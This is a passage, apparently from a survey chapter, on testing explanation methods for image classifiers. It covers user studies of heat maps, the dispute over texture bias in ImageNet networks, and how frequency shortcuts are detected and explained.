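In other studies, participants give an overall verdict. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps mostly highlighted the background too. Thirteen of the 15 methods produced maps with a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 to one that marked only the background, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1.

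For the user study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
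| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who rated the model that relied on backgrounds said the heat map had not highlighted the part they expected, yet some of them still recommended the model. Participants rejected other defective models more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The study had no group without heat maps, so the ratings can't show how much the maps helped. The 200-person study of 2022 added such a group.

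People's verdicts on whether a model is fit for deployment also depend on how much they mind a bias, not only on whether they noticed it. In pilot studies for Two4Two, participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so Sixt and colleagues asked about relevance instead. A high rating in a deployment study may therefore come from someone who found the cue and thought it acceptable.

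Explanations can raise people's rating of a model without giving them any relevant information. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Its inputs were personal records, not images. One group saw eight candidates with the model's decisions and little else. Another group also saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's scores and similar past candidates, all correct but useless for judging fairness.

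The group with the extra material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with about 70% for the others, and gave it a mean trust score of 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the full rule. Correll and colleagues chose the material to mislead, so this doesn't show that ordinary debugging tools have the same effect, but a study that measures only trust could rate a bad tool highly.

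### Predicting the model's answers

A person who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed the checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new pictures without maps. While studying, some participants also saw a heat map explaining the model's answers, some saw no map, and others saw a sham map that marked whatever stands out in a picture, without using the model.

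The score divides one group's accuracy by that of the group without maps:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{person with maps predicts the model's answer})}{P(\text{person without maps predicts the model's answer})}$$

The first task used a model that separated huskies from wolves by their backgrounds, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps and 61.4% for people with sham maps. Averaged over the three rounds, utility was 1.34 for Grad-CAM, 1.22 for occlusion and 1.20 for SmoothGrad. This is good evidence that heat maps can help people understand a shortcut, at least when it is plainly visible and next to the animal.

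In the second task, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that people couldn't tell apart by outline. Three methods helped significantly, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad both had a utility of 1.13. In the third task, an ImageNet model had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and half of the pictures were ones it got wrong. None of the six methods helped, and the best had a utility of 1.00.

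Colin and colleagues tried to explain why the heat maps failed on foxes. The maps were no less accurate by the usual technical measure and no more complicated than on the other tasks, but the regions they highlighted looked much alike in the two classes. A map can direct someone to a fox's ears without showing whether their width, outline or colour matters. This explanation rests on only three tasks, but it fits the Two4Two results, where highlighted regions could not separate colour from shape. It suggests that heat maps would fail for cues such as texture or brightness, even with attentive users.

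Researchers still use this task. *VisionLogic* (2025) has participants study explanations and then predict answers without them, while a control group sees none. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) scores people's predictions of a bird classifier's choice separately from their own identifications of the bird. The distinction matters because someone who knows birds can name the right species and still fail to predict the model's mistake.

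*ConSim* (2025) replaces the human participants with a language model, which makes the test much cheaper. But the model may not reproduce people's belief that a relevant cue must appear every time, so it could give a good score to an explanation that people would misread.

### Describing a group of errors

Grouping tools rely on a person to describe each group of errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these descriptions are true. The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs on which an object detector did badly, and wrote down what kind of photograph the detector had trouble with. Each group came from one of two tools, Domino or PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the errors.

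The researchers planted no biases, so they checked each description against further photographs. For a description such as "broccoli on pizza", they collected up to 40 matching photographs and measured how often the detector found the broccoli. They counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its average for that object. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

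Participants were right 35% of the time with random errors, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions would have led a developer to look for a problem that didn't exist.

Descriptions of groups that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a group matched a person's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two tools. The tools can also mislead because they look for errors. If a model recognises 90% of zebras pictured with people, a tool can still group together the 10% that the model misses, which makes it seem that the people in the pictures are the problem. The three participants who looked at each group all gave the same description for only 25% of the groups,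 and all three gave different descriptions for 30%.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested the tools without human participants. Their system, SpotCheck, generates pictures of simple shapes and trains a network to detect whether a picture contains a square. To create a weakness, the researchers mislabel all training pictures of one kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. Because they then know every weakness the network has, they can count how many a tool misses and how many it reports that don't exist.

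A weakness counted as found if a tool's groups covered at least 80% of the affected pictures, counting only groups in which at least 80% of the pictures were affected. The researchers lowered both thresholds to 50% for a similar test on real photographs.

| Tool | Weaknesses found, drawn shapes | False groups, drawn shapes | Weaknesses found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
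| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

All four did much worse on photographs, despite the easier standard. When a model had several weaknesses, they found a smaller share of them, often because they merged two into one group. They were also less likely to find a weakness that depended on the square's position, which is a property of the layout rather than of any object.

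PlaneSpot had the best automated scores here, but participants in Johnson and colleagues' user study did better with Domino. That difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to choose a tool on automated scores alone. Colin and colleagues similarly found that the technical accuracy of heat maps did not predict how much they helped users.

Letting a program write the descriptions removes disagreement between people but introduces other errors. *HiBug2* (2025) cites earlier tools that produced phrases such as "a photo of setup by banana". HiBug2 first generates a list of visual attributes for the task, then looks for combinations of them on which the model makes many errors. It would miss a weakness that depends on an attribute not on the list.

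### What the four tasks measure

| Task | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the model for deployment | People act on what they see | Whether they found the cue, or didn't mind it |
| Say which attributes matter | People can pick the cue from a list | Whether they would have thought of it themselves |
| Predict the model's answers | People have learned a rule that works on new pictures | Whether they can state the rule or see that it is a flaw |
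| Describe a group of errors | People can say where the model fails | Which cue causes the failure |

As in the 1,000-person survey on planted triggers, the list makes the second task easier than real debugging. Sixt and colleagues' participants had to consider colour because they were asked about it. In the more recent *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants mark irrelevant concepts in two models. The instructions first describe the wolf classifier that relied on snow, and the researchers added some possibly spurious concepts to one model's list. Such a study can show that people recognise a bad concept when they read its name, which is useful for repairing a model whose concepts already have names.

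Of the four tasks, only describing errors required people to come up with the answer in their own words, but it would miss many shortcuts. If a hospital tag predicts the diagnosis in every picture a developer has, relying on the tag causes few mistakes, so there is no group of errors to describe. Asking people to predict the model's answers would reveal this shortcut only if the test included pictures with the tag moved or removed. Colin and colleagues did something similar with their husky and wolf pictures. They included equal numbers that the model got right and wrong, so that people who simply recognised the animal would predict badly.

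## Texture bias in image classifiers: discovery by conflicting images, and the dispute over it

Texture bias arose in networks through ordinary training on ImageNet, without anyone planting it. At the time, many researchers assumed that these networks recognised objects by their shape. On that view, the early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers recognise a car. Explanation tools seemed to support this view, because visualisations of the later layers often highlighted parts of objects.

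Other results didn't fit the idea that networks rely on shape. Networks could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, but they did badly on sketches. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks relied more on shape or texture. They began with silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had trained on photographs and might have failed on anything that didn't look like one. A fairer test needed natural-looking pictures in which the shape matched one class and the texture another.

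### A cat with elephant skin

The researchers made these pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. In their best-known example, they gave a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 classified the original as a tabby cat with 71.1% confidence and the repainted version as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

The full set combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures, all from 16 everyday categories, to produce 1,280 images. The 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category were not counted. For objects without a distinctive surface, such as bottles, the texture was a picture of many of the objects side by side. All four networks in the study had correctly classified every source picture.

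Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The measure was

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape's category and the texture's category. Suppose a network gives the shape's category for 150 of the 1,200 remaining images, the texture's category for 450 and some other category for 600. Its shape bias is $150/600 = 25\%$, and the 600 other answers have no effect on the score.

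People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A network trained on a different photograph collection was also biased towards texture. But the texture bias was weaker when the researchers filled silhouettes with a texture instead of using style transfer, so its size depended partly on how they made the images.

### Training on restyled pictures

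To reduce the bias, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This made texture a poor guide to the class but preserved most of the shape. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Since the same architecture could learn to rely on either texture or shape, they concluded that the texture bias came from the training data and not from the network's design.

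| Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Object detection score | Error on distorted pictures (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Restyled | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Restyled pictures helped most when the researchers mixed them with ordinary ones. Training on restyled pictures alone lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 16 percentage points and didn't reduce the average error on distorted pictures, although it helped with some distortions, such as random noise.

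### Why a heat map could not have settled the question

A cat's shape and fur occupy the same pixels, as do the colour and shape of the invented animals, so even a perfect heat map of an ordinary photograph couldn't show whether the network used the shape or the fur.

Heat maps can be more informative on conflict images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) ran Grad-CAM on them. The maps highlighted patches spread over the object for a network with a strong shape bias, but small patches or scattered areas of background for a standard ResNet-50. Style transfer applies the texture to the background too, so a network that uses texture can find it there. But researchers had to suspect texture before they could make such images, and the networks' answers on those images already showed the bias without heat maps.

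### Preferring a cue and needing it

Conflict images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, but they don't measure how much its accuracy depends on either one. For example, a network might be able to recognise a cat from its shape alone or from the texture of its fur alone, but always follow texture on conflict images. Its shape bias would be 0%, yet removing the texture from ordinary photographs wouldn't lower its accuracy.

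*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and also criticises the original experiment. In its images, style transfer carried over colour and pieces of contour along with the texture. The texture also covered the whole image, so there was more evidence for its category than for the shape's. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

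Their own experiment removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt the overall shape, then used a 6×6 grid to also break up local shape, such as the contours of individual parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the results. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

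| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed but only 28% when local shape was broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Better training reduced this reliance on local shape in the same architecture.

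The interventions differ in strength, which weakens the comparison between the columns. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 80% and 28% may reflect how much of each cue the interventions removed. However, the researchers got similar results when they repeated their tests on several photograph collections with a blur that removes more texture.

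Shuffling also adds artificial lines where the tiles meet. When the researchers drew the lines of an 8×8 grid on unshuffled pictures, the basic ResNet-50's score fell to 0.54, compared with 0.07 for actual shuffling. The lines therefore lower the score considerably, but they don't explain the whole drop.

Like other deletion tests, texture-removal tests can miss a cue when the classifier can use another in its place. A texture may therefore seem unimportant even though a misleading one would change the classifier's answer.

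The dispute is partly about what counts as texture and what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture full of bottles as a texture and accepted that textures can contain small shapes. Burgert and colleagues counted the contour of a bottle's neck as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by their necks could therefore count as texture-biased in the first study and as reliant on local shape in the second.

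Reliance on texture also varies with the task. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing the texture hurt ResNet-50 networks trained on aerial and satellite images much more than networks trained on everyday photographs. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, so using texture there is reasonable. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, but the removal test doesn't show whether this colour is a genuine sign of disease or an accident of how a hospital prepares its slides.

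### Measuring shape and texture separately

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the shape-bias ratio itself. A model that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that gets them right in 80% and 20%. A model's shape bias can therefore rise when it gets worse at using texture, without getting any better at using shape.

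Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their classes, the networks on average named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. Restricting the answers to preselected classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%. These averages would give a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one, for the same networks and images.

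Their replacement shows each cue on its own. It has 6,000 images from ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. The score for each cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the correct class in the model's ranking. If the correct class ranks first, second and fourth on three images, the score is $(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4})/3 \approx 0.58$. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on conflict images.

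This supports Burgert and colleagues, but not decisively. The shapes and textures come from different classes, so the balance depends partly on whether hourglasses are easier to recognise than strawberries. A model's ability to use a cue on its own also doesn't show which cue it follows when both are present. Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by checking that training methods had the expected effects, which is weaker than checking the test against a known answer.

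Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) test the use of overall shape more directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square tiles are arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it recognises both, so it can't succeed by using the tiles' texture alone. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 tries.

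Among 86 models, a vision transformer trained on ordinary labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned images, scored 77.8% with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. Training on restyled images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score.

Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested networks on shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures recognised 14.3% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for a standard ResNet-50. Their own network, trained on pictures that were at first blurred, pale and low in contrast, as a baby might see them, recognised 36.2%. Restyled training therefore seems to have made networks less dependent on texture without making them much better at recognising whole shapes.

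### Does a higher shape bias make a better classifier?

Geirhos and colleagues had suggested that networks would be more robust if they relied more on shape. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 networks, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so differences in architecture couldn't affect the comparison. The tests covered ordinary pictures, distorted pictures, changes of medium such as sketches, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to cause mistakes.

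Gavrikov and Keuper found only one consistent pattern across all 48 networks: those with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary pictures. Among networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, those with a shape bias of about 50% did best on the attacks and on pictures in other media, such as sketches. Among the other networks, shape bias was moderately linked to performance on pictures in other media. The study also examined two biases involving spatial frequencies, but no single bias explained performance on all four kinds of test.

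Even the link between shape bias and ordinary accuracy depends on how shape bias is measured. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate ResNet-50s had a stronger texture preference on conflict images but a stronger shape preference on the separate images. These are correlations among existing networks, so they don't show that changing a network's shape bias would change its accuracy. A low shape bias is therefore not a defect in itself, though it becomes one when a model has to recognise objects whose textures have changed.

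### Does the bias persist in newer models?

On conflict images, ordinary classifiers still tend to follow texture. Lu and colleagues measured a shape bias of 34% for a standard ResNet-50 trained on a newer set of 1.5 million images, and 90% for the same architecture after their infant-like training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision encoders relied mostly on texture in a small conflict dataset, and that adding language guidance during training shifted them towards shape. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), models trained to generate images leaned towards shape, though the results varied considerably between objects.

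Models that combine vision and language are less biased towards texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the original conflict images to such models and asked them to choose a category. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with about 60% for CLIP, the image encoder in many of them. Shape bias in these models also depends partly on how the request is worded. Changing the wording moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on its accuracy.

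Those models are now old. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested current open models, including Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5, on seven other conflicts. The one closest to shape against texture combines the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse structure in 79.5% of their valid answers, while four of the models did so in 42% to 60%. Asking the models to attend to the coarse structure raised their figures by only 7 to 15 percentage points. Fine detail includes outlines as well as texture, so this is only indirect evidence that the models still differ from human vision.

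### What would count as verification

Conflict tests help predict how a model will fail when a texture is misleading, as when a wildlife classifier is given a photo of an animal with an unusual coat. Removal tests help predict how it will fail when the texture is missing, for example because a camera has blurred it. The claim that a model relies on texture is best supported when the results of both kinds of test support it.

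Both sides of the dispute agree that the basic ResNet-50 depends on texture more than people do, and that CLIP is closer to people. ResNet-50 classifies most conflict images by texture, and it loses about 20% of its accuracy when texture is smoothed, compared with 2% for people. The two sides disagree about whether texture is the cue ResNet-50 depends on most, so the stronger claim in the original paper's title remains unsettled.

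Networks trained on restyled pictures to reduce texture bias did well on conflict images, but blurring, which removes fine texture, generally hurt them more than it hurt ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that these networks relied on the sharp edges common in paintings. If so, the training made the networks rely on a different kind of fine detail, and testing on conflict images alone would not have revealed this.

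## Frequency shortcuts: how they are found and what explanations show of them

A spatial frequency is the number of times brightness rises and falls across a picture. The gradual darkening of an evening sky has a low frequency, and the hairs in an animal's fur have high ones. Blurring a photograph removes high frequencies and keeps low ones, so the fine detail disappears and the broad areas of light and dark remain.

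The Fourier transform calculates how much of each frequency a signal contains. People do something similar with music: according to *Time-domain and Frequency-domain Signals and their Analysis* (2020), the brain uses the frequencies in a sound to separate the instruments and voices. For a row of $N$ pixels with brightness $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the transform at frequency $k$ is

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

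The formula compares the row with a wave that completes $k$ cycles across it. The size of $X_k$ is the strength of that wave in the row, and its angle gives the position of the wave's peaks. At $k=0$ the wave is flat, so $X_0$ is the total brightness. Frequencies $k$ and $N-k$ are mirror images and have the same strength. A photograph has waves in two directions, so each of its frequencies is a pair $(u,v)$. Adding all the waves gives back the original picture.

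A frequency shortcut consists of a few waves that each cover the whole picture, so it has no location for a heat map to mark.

### A model that responds to one frequency

Take a row of eight pixels and a model that weights them by $(1, 0, -1, 0, 1, 0, -1, 0)$ and adds up the results. The gradient for each pixel is its weight, so a heat map of the gradient is spread along the whole row. The Fourier transform of the same weights is zero except at one frequency and its mirror:

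| Position $n$ or frequency $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at pixel $n$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Transform at frequency $k$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Both rows describe the model completely, but only the second shows that it detects a pattern with two cycles.

Suppose the pixels have brightness 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. The model's score is 1.6. Replacing any one of the four pixels it uses with mid-grey (0.5) lowers the score only to 1.2. Filtering out frequency 2 and its mirror turns the whole row mid-grey and lowers the score to 0.

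Frequencies describe a local cue poorly. If a model uses only the first pixel, the Fourier transform of its weights has the same magnitude at all eight frequencies. A frequency map of a model that relies on a small hospital tag would be similarly spread out.

### Pictures built from chosen frequencies

Earlier research had found that networks trained to fit curves learn low frequencies first. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, tested whether this also holds for classifiers. They divided the spectrum into four bands, from low to high, and generated small pictures from randomly chosen frequencies. There were four datasets, each with a different "special" band and the same four classes:

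| Class | Frequencies in its pictures |
|---|---|
| C0 | The three other bands, plus a fixed diagonal pattern |
| C1 | The three other bands |
| C2 | All four bands |
| C3 | The special band only |

In all four datasets, the network learned C3 first, even when the special band was the highest. Classifiers therefore seem to start with whichever frequencies best distinguish a class, and these need not be low.

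The researchers then removed two bands from the test pictures. C2 contains all four bands, so a network that still recognised it didn't need the full spectrum. The recognition rate for C2 changed by only one percentage point when the special band was the lowest or the highest, but it fell by 9 and 18 points in the other two datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that all four networks had learned frequency shortcuts, but the C2 results are good evidence of this only for the two networks whose rate barely changed.

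### Keeping 5% of the spectrum

For photographs, Wang and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes. They first compared the classes without using a network. If $E_c(u,v)$ is the average strength of frequency $(u,v)$ in pictures of class $c$, their measure is

$$\mathrm{ADCS}_c(u,v) = \sum_{c' \neq c} \mathrm{sign}\big(E_c(u,v) - E_{c'}(u,v)\big)$$

With ten classes, a class's score at a given frequency ranges from −9, if every other class is stronger at that frequency, to 9, if every other class is weaker. Zebras scored high at middle and high frequencies, while hummingbirds scored low almost everywhere. The network also learned these two classes faster than the others. A developer could calculate these scores before training a model, but they show only which frequencies a model could exploit.

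To find out which ones it did exploit, the researchers removed a single frequency from all the test pictures of a class and recorded how much the network's error rose. They repeated this for every frequency and kept the 5% that mattered most. They then reduced the whole test set, including the other classes, to those frequencies. These are some results for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50:

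| Class | Recognised, full pictures | Recognised, 5% of frequencies | Other classes mistaken for it, full pictures | Other classes mistaken for it, 5% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 1.3% | 18.9% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Hummingbird | 94% | 40% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Wagon | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues count a class as having a shortcut if both rates are high on the reduced pictures, as they are for zebras and container ships. The mistakes suggest that the remaining frequencies lead the network to answer "zebra" whatever the picture originally showed. They could also arise because the network has to choose some class and may tend to choose the same one for strange pictures. Repeating the test with random sets of frequencies of the same size would show how much of the effect this tendency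 explains.

Another example supports the zebra result. The network classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with 99.8% confidence, and a horse as an ox. When the researchers blended the two pictures, 40% clothes and 60% horse, the network's confidence in "zebra" was still 97.3%.

Changing how the network was trained weakened some shortcuts and strengthened others. Training on restyled pictures, the remedy for texture bias, cut recognition of reduced zebra pictures from 80% to 6%. But the network trained this way recognised 98% of the reduced Siamese cat pictures and mistook 55% of the other reduced pictures for Siamese cats. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted pictures, weakened the zebra shortcut and strengthened the one for container ships.

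The researchers also tested the networks on drawings, toys and other renditions of related classes. ResNet-18 got 37% right on average but only 3% of the horses, which the researchers attribute to the horses' lack of stripes. However, a horse counted as correct only if the network called it a zebra, and failing to do so is not clearly a mistake. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut did harm.

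### Searching all of ImageNet

Removing one frequency at a time is slow, and it can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, replaced it with a search that starts with large blocks of the spectrum:

1. Divide the spectrum into 16 blocks and draw 500 random sets, each with 60% of the blocks.
2. Reduce a sample of training pictures to each set and record the network's error on every class.
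3. For each class, keep the sets with the lowest error, divide them into smaller blocks, and again draw 60%.

After six rounds, about 5% of the spectrum ($0.6^6$) is left. For ResNet-18 on all 1,000 classes, the search took 198 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers estimate that the earlier method would have taken 8,500 hours.

The search also found sets of frequencies that the earlier method had missed. On the ten-class data, ResNet-18 recognised 90% of oxen from the frequencies the new search chose, compared with 2% from those chosen one at a time. For airliners, the figures were 88% and 8%.

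The 2025 study counts a class as having a shortcut if the network recognises more than a chosen share of its reduced pictures. This drops the check on mistakes, which makes some results harder to interpret. Only one ImageNet class, "window screen", qualified at a threshold of 90%. ResNet-18 recognised 66% of its full pictures and 94% of its reduced ones. The network may rely on the regular mesh of a screen. But a picture built from a few frequencies can also have a mesh-like pattern, so the network might label a reduced picture of a dog "window screen" too.

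Wang and colleagues then compared classes with and without shortcuts on other test sets. The networks did better on the shortcut classes when the pictures had fog, noise or other distortions, and also under adversarial attacks. These changes mostly preserve texture. For example, a zebra in light fog still has its stripes at the usual spacing. The networks did worse on the shortcut classes in a collection of cartoons, paintings and toys, where a zebra may have only a few thick stripes or none. On sketches, the two groups were about equal, so the shortcut classes had lost their usual advantage.

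This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut, because the classes compared may also differ in other ways. A frequency shortcut also doesn't always make a model worse. CCT, a compact transformer, was the most prone to frequency shortcuts of the four models in the study, but it scored 57.7% on distorted pictures, compared with 48.9% for ResNet-50. The two were almost equal on ordinary pictures. CCT seems to have learned other features as well.

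### Low frequencies where fine detail matters

In some tasks, the network relies on coarse shading even though the useful evidence is fine texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tissue slides, textiles, ground surfaces, AI-generated pictures, galaxies and satellite images. They grouped each picture's frequencies into diagonal bands, from coarse to fine, and removed one band at a time from the test pictures. The drop in accuracy measures how much the network depends on the removed band.

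In the first four tasks, most of the accuracy came from a few of the lowest bands. The lowest band accounted for 28% on ground surfaces and 24% on tissue slides. Şirin and colleagues describe these frequencies as background features, such as shading or camera effects.

To fix this, they removed the lowest frequency bands from both the training and test pictures and retrained the networks from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose by up to 10%. On tissue slides, ResNet-50 improved from 0.84 to 0.88, close to the 0.90 of Hibou-L, a specialised model more than ten times its size. On foggy pictures, where the original networks had lost up to 70%, accuracy rose by up to 40%. Fog mainly alters low frequencies, which the retrained networks no longer used. Results on blurred pictures were mixed, because blur damages the fine detail the retrained networks depend on.

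A shortcut normally helps on ordinary test pictures, so it is unusual for results there to improve when it is removed. The improvement shows that the fine detail contained useful evidence that the original networks had failed to learn. However, the low frequencies need not have been misleading. After removing the lowest bands, the researchers rescaled the pictures, which strengthened the remaining detail and may alone have made it easier to learn. Rescaling the fine detail without removing anything would distinguish the two explanations.

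The remedy also doesn't suit every task. On galaxies and satellite images, where shape matters too, it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1% but raised accuracy on distorted images by 3% to 7%. Among large pretrained models tested on ground surfaces, removing the lowest frequency bands slightly improved DinoV2, left DinoV3 stable, and made CLIP much worse. Şirin and colleagues present the removal as a diagnostic method and leave finding the best correction to future work.

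A related failure occurred with infrared images of prostate tissue, which contain more chemical information than ordinary stained slides. *Anatomy of a failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained to find tumours in each kind of image. The infrared networks were less accurate (76.4% versus 83.9%). The researchers suppressed one range of frequencies at a time and found that over 70% of the infrared networks' total response came from patterns with fewer than 3.5 cycles per image. For the stained-slide networks, 51% came from patterns with more than 56 cycles per image.

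They confirmed this by averaging each infrared image into a single reading with no spatial detail and retraining. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, so the original networks had gained almost nothing from spatial detail. Heat maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, were a partial warning, because the regions they highlighted missed the tumour more often with infrared images than with stained slides. But the heat maps couldn't show that the networks were ignoring fine detail.

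### Relevance for frequencies instead of pixels

An explanation tool can also assign importance directly to frequencies. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) do this for sound and other signals in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*. They add a layer in front of a trained network to convert frequencies back into the original signal. The network's outputs stay the same, but layer-wise relevance propagation can continue one step further, from points in time to frequencies.

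If frequency $k$ contributes $c_{k,n}$ to the signal at point $n$, and that point has relevance $R_n$, the frequency receives

$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{c_{k,n}}{x_n} R_n$$

The total relevance is the same whether it is assigned to pixels or to frequencies. In the eight-pixel example, multiplying each pixel by its weight gives a relevance of 0.9 for each of the two bright pixels and −0.1 for each of the two dark ones, which wrongly suggests that the model mainly uses the bright pixels. When relevance is assigned to frequencies, it is 0.8 at $k=2$, 0.8 at its mirror frequency and zero elsewhere.

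Vielhaben and colleagues first tested the method on artificial signals in which a network had to detect four known frequencies. On average, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies, or 80% when the signals were noisy. Plain gradients scored 51% without noise and 46% with it. Integrated Gradients did as well as relevance propagation when it was also applied to frequencies, so the gain came mostly from describing the signals by their frequencies.

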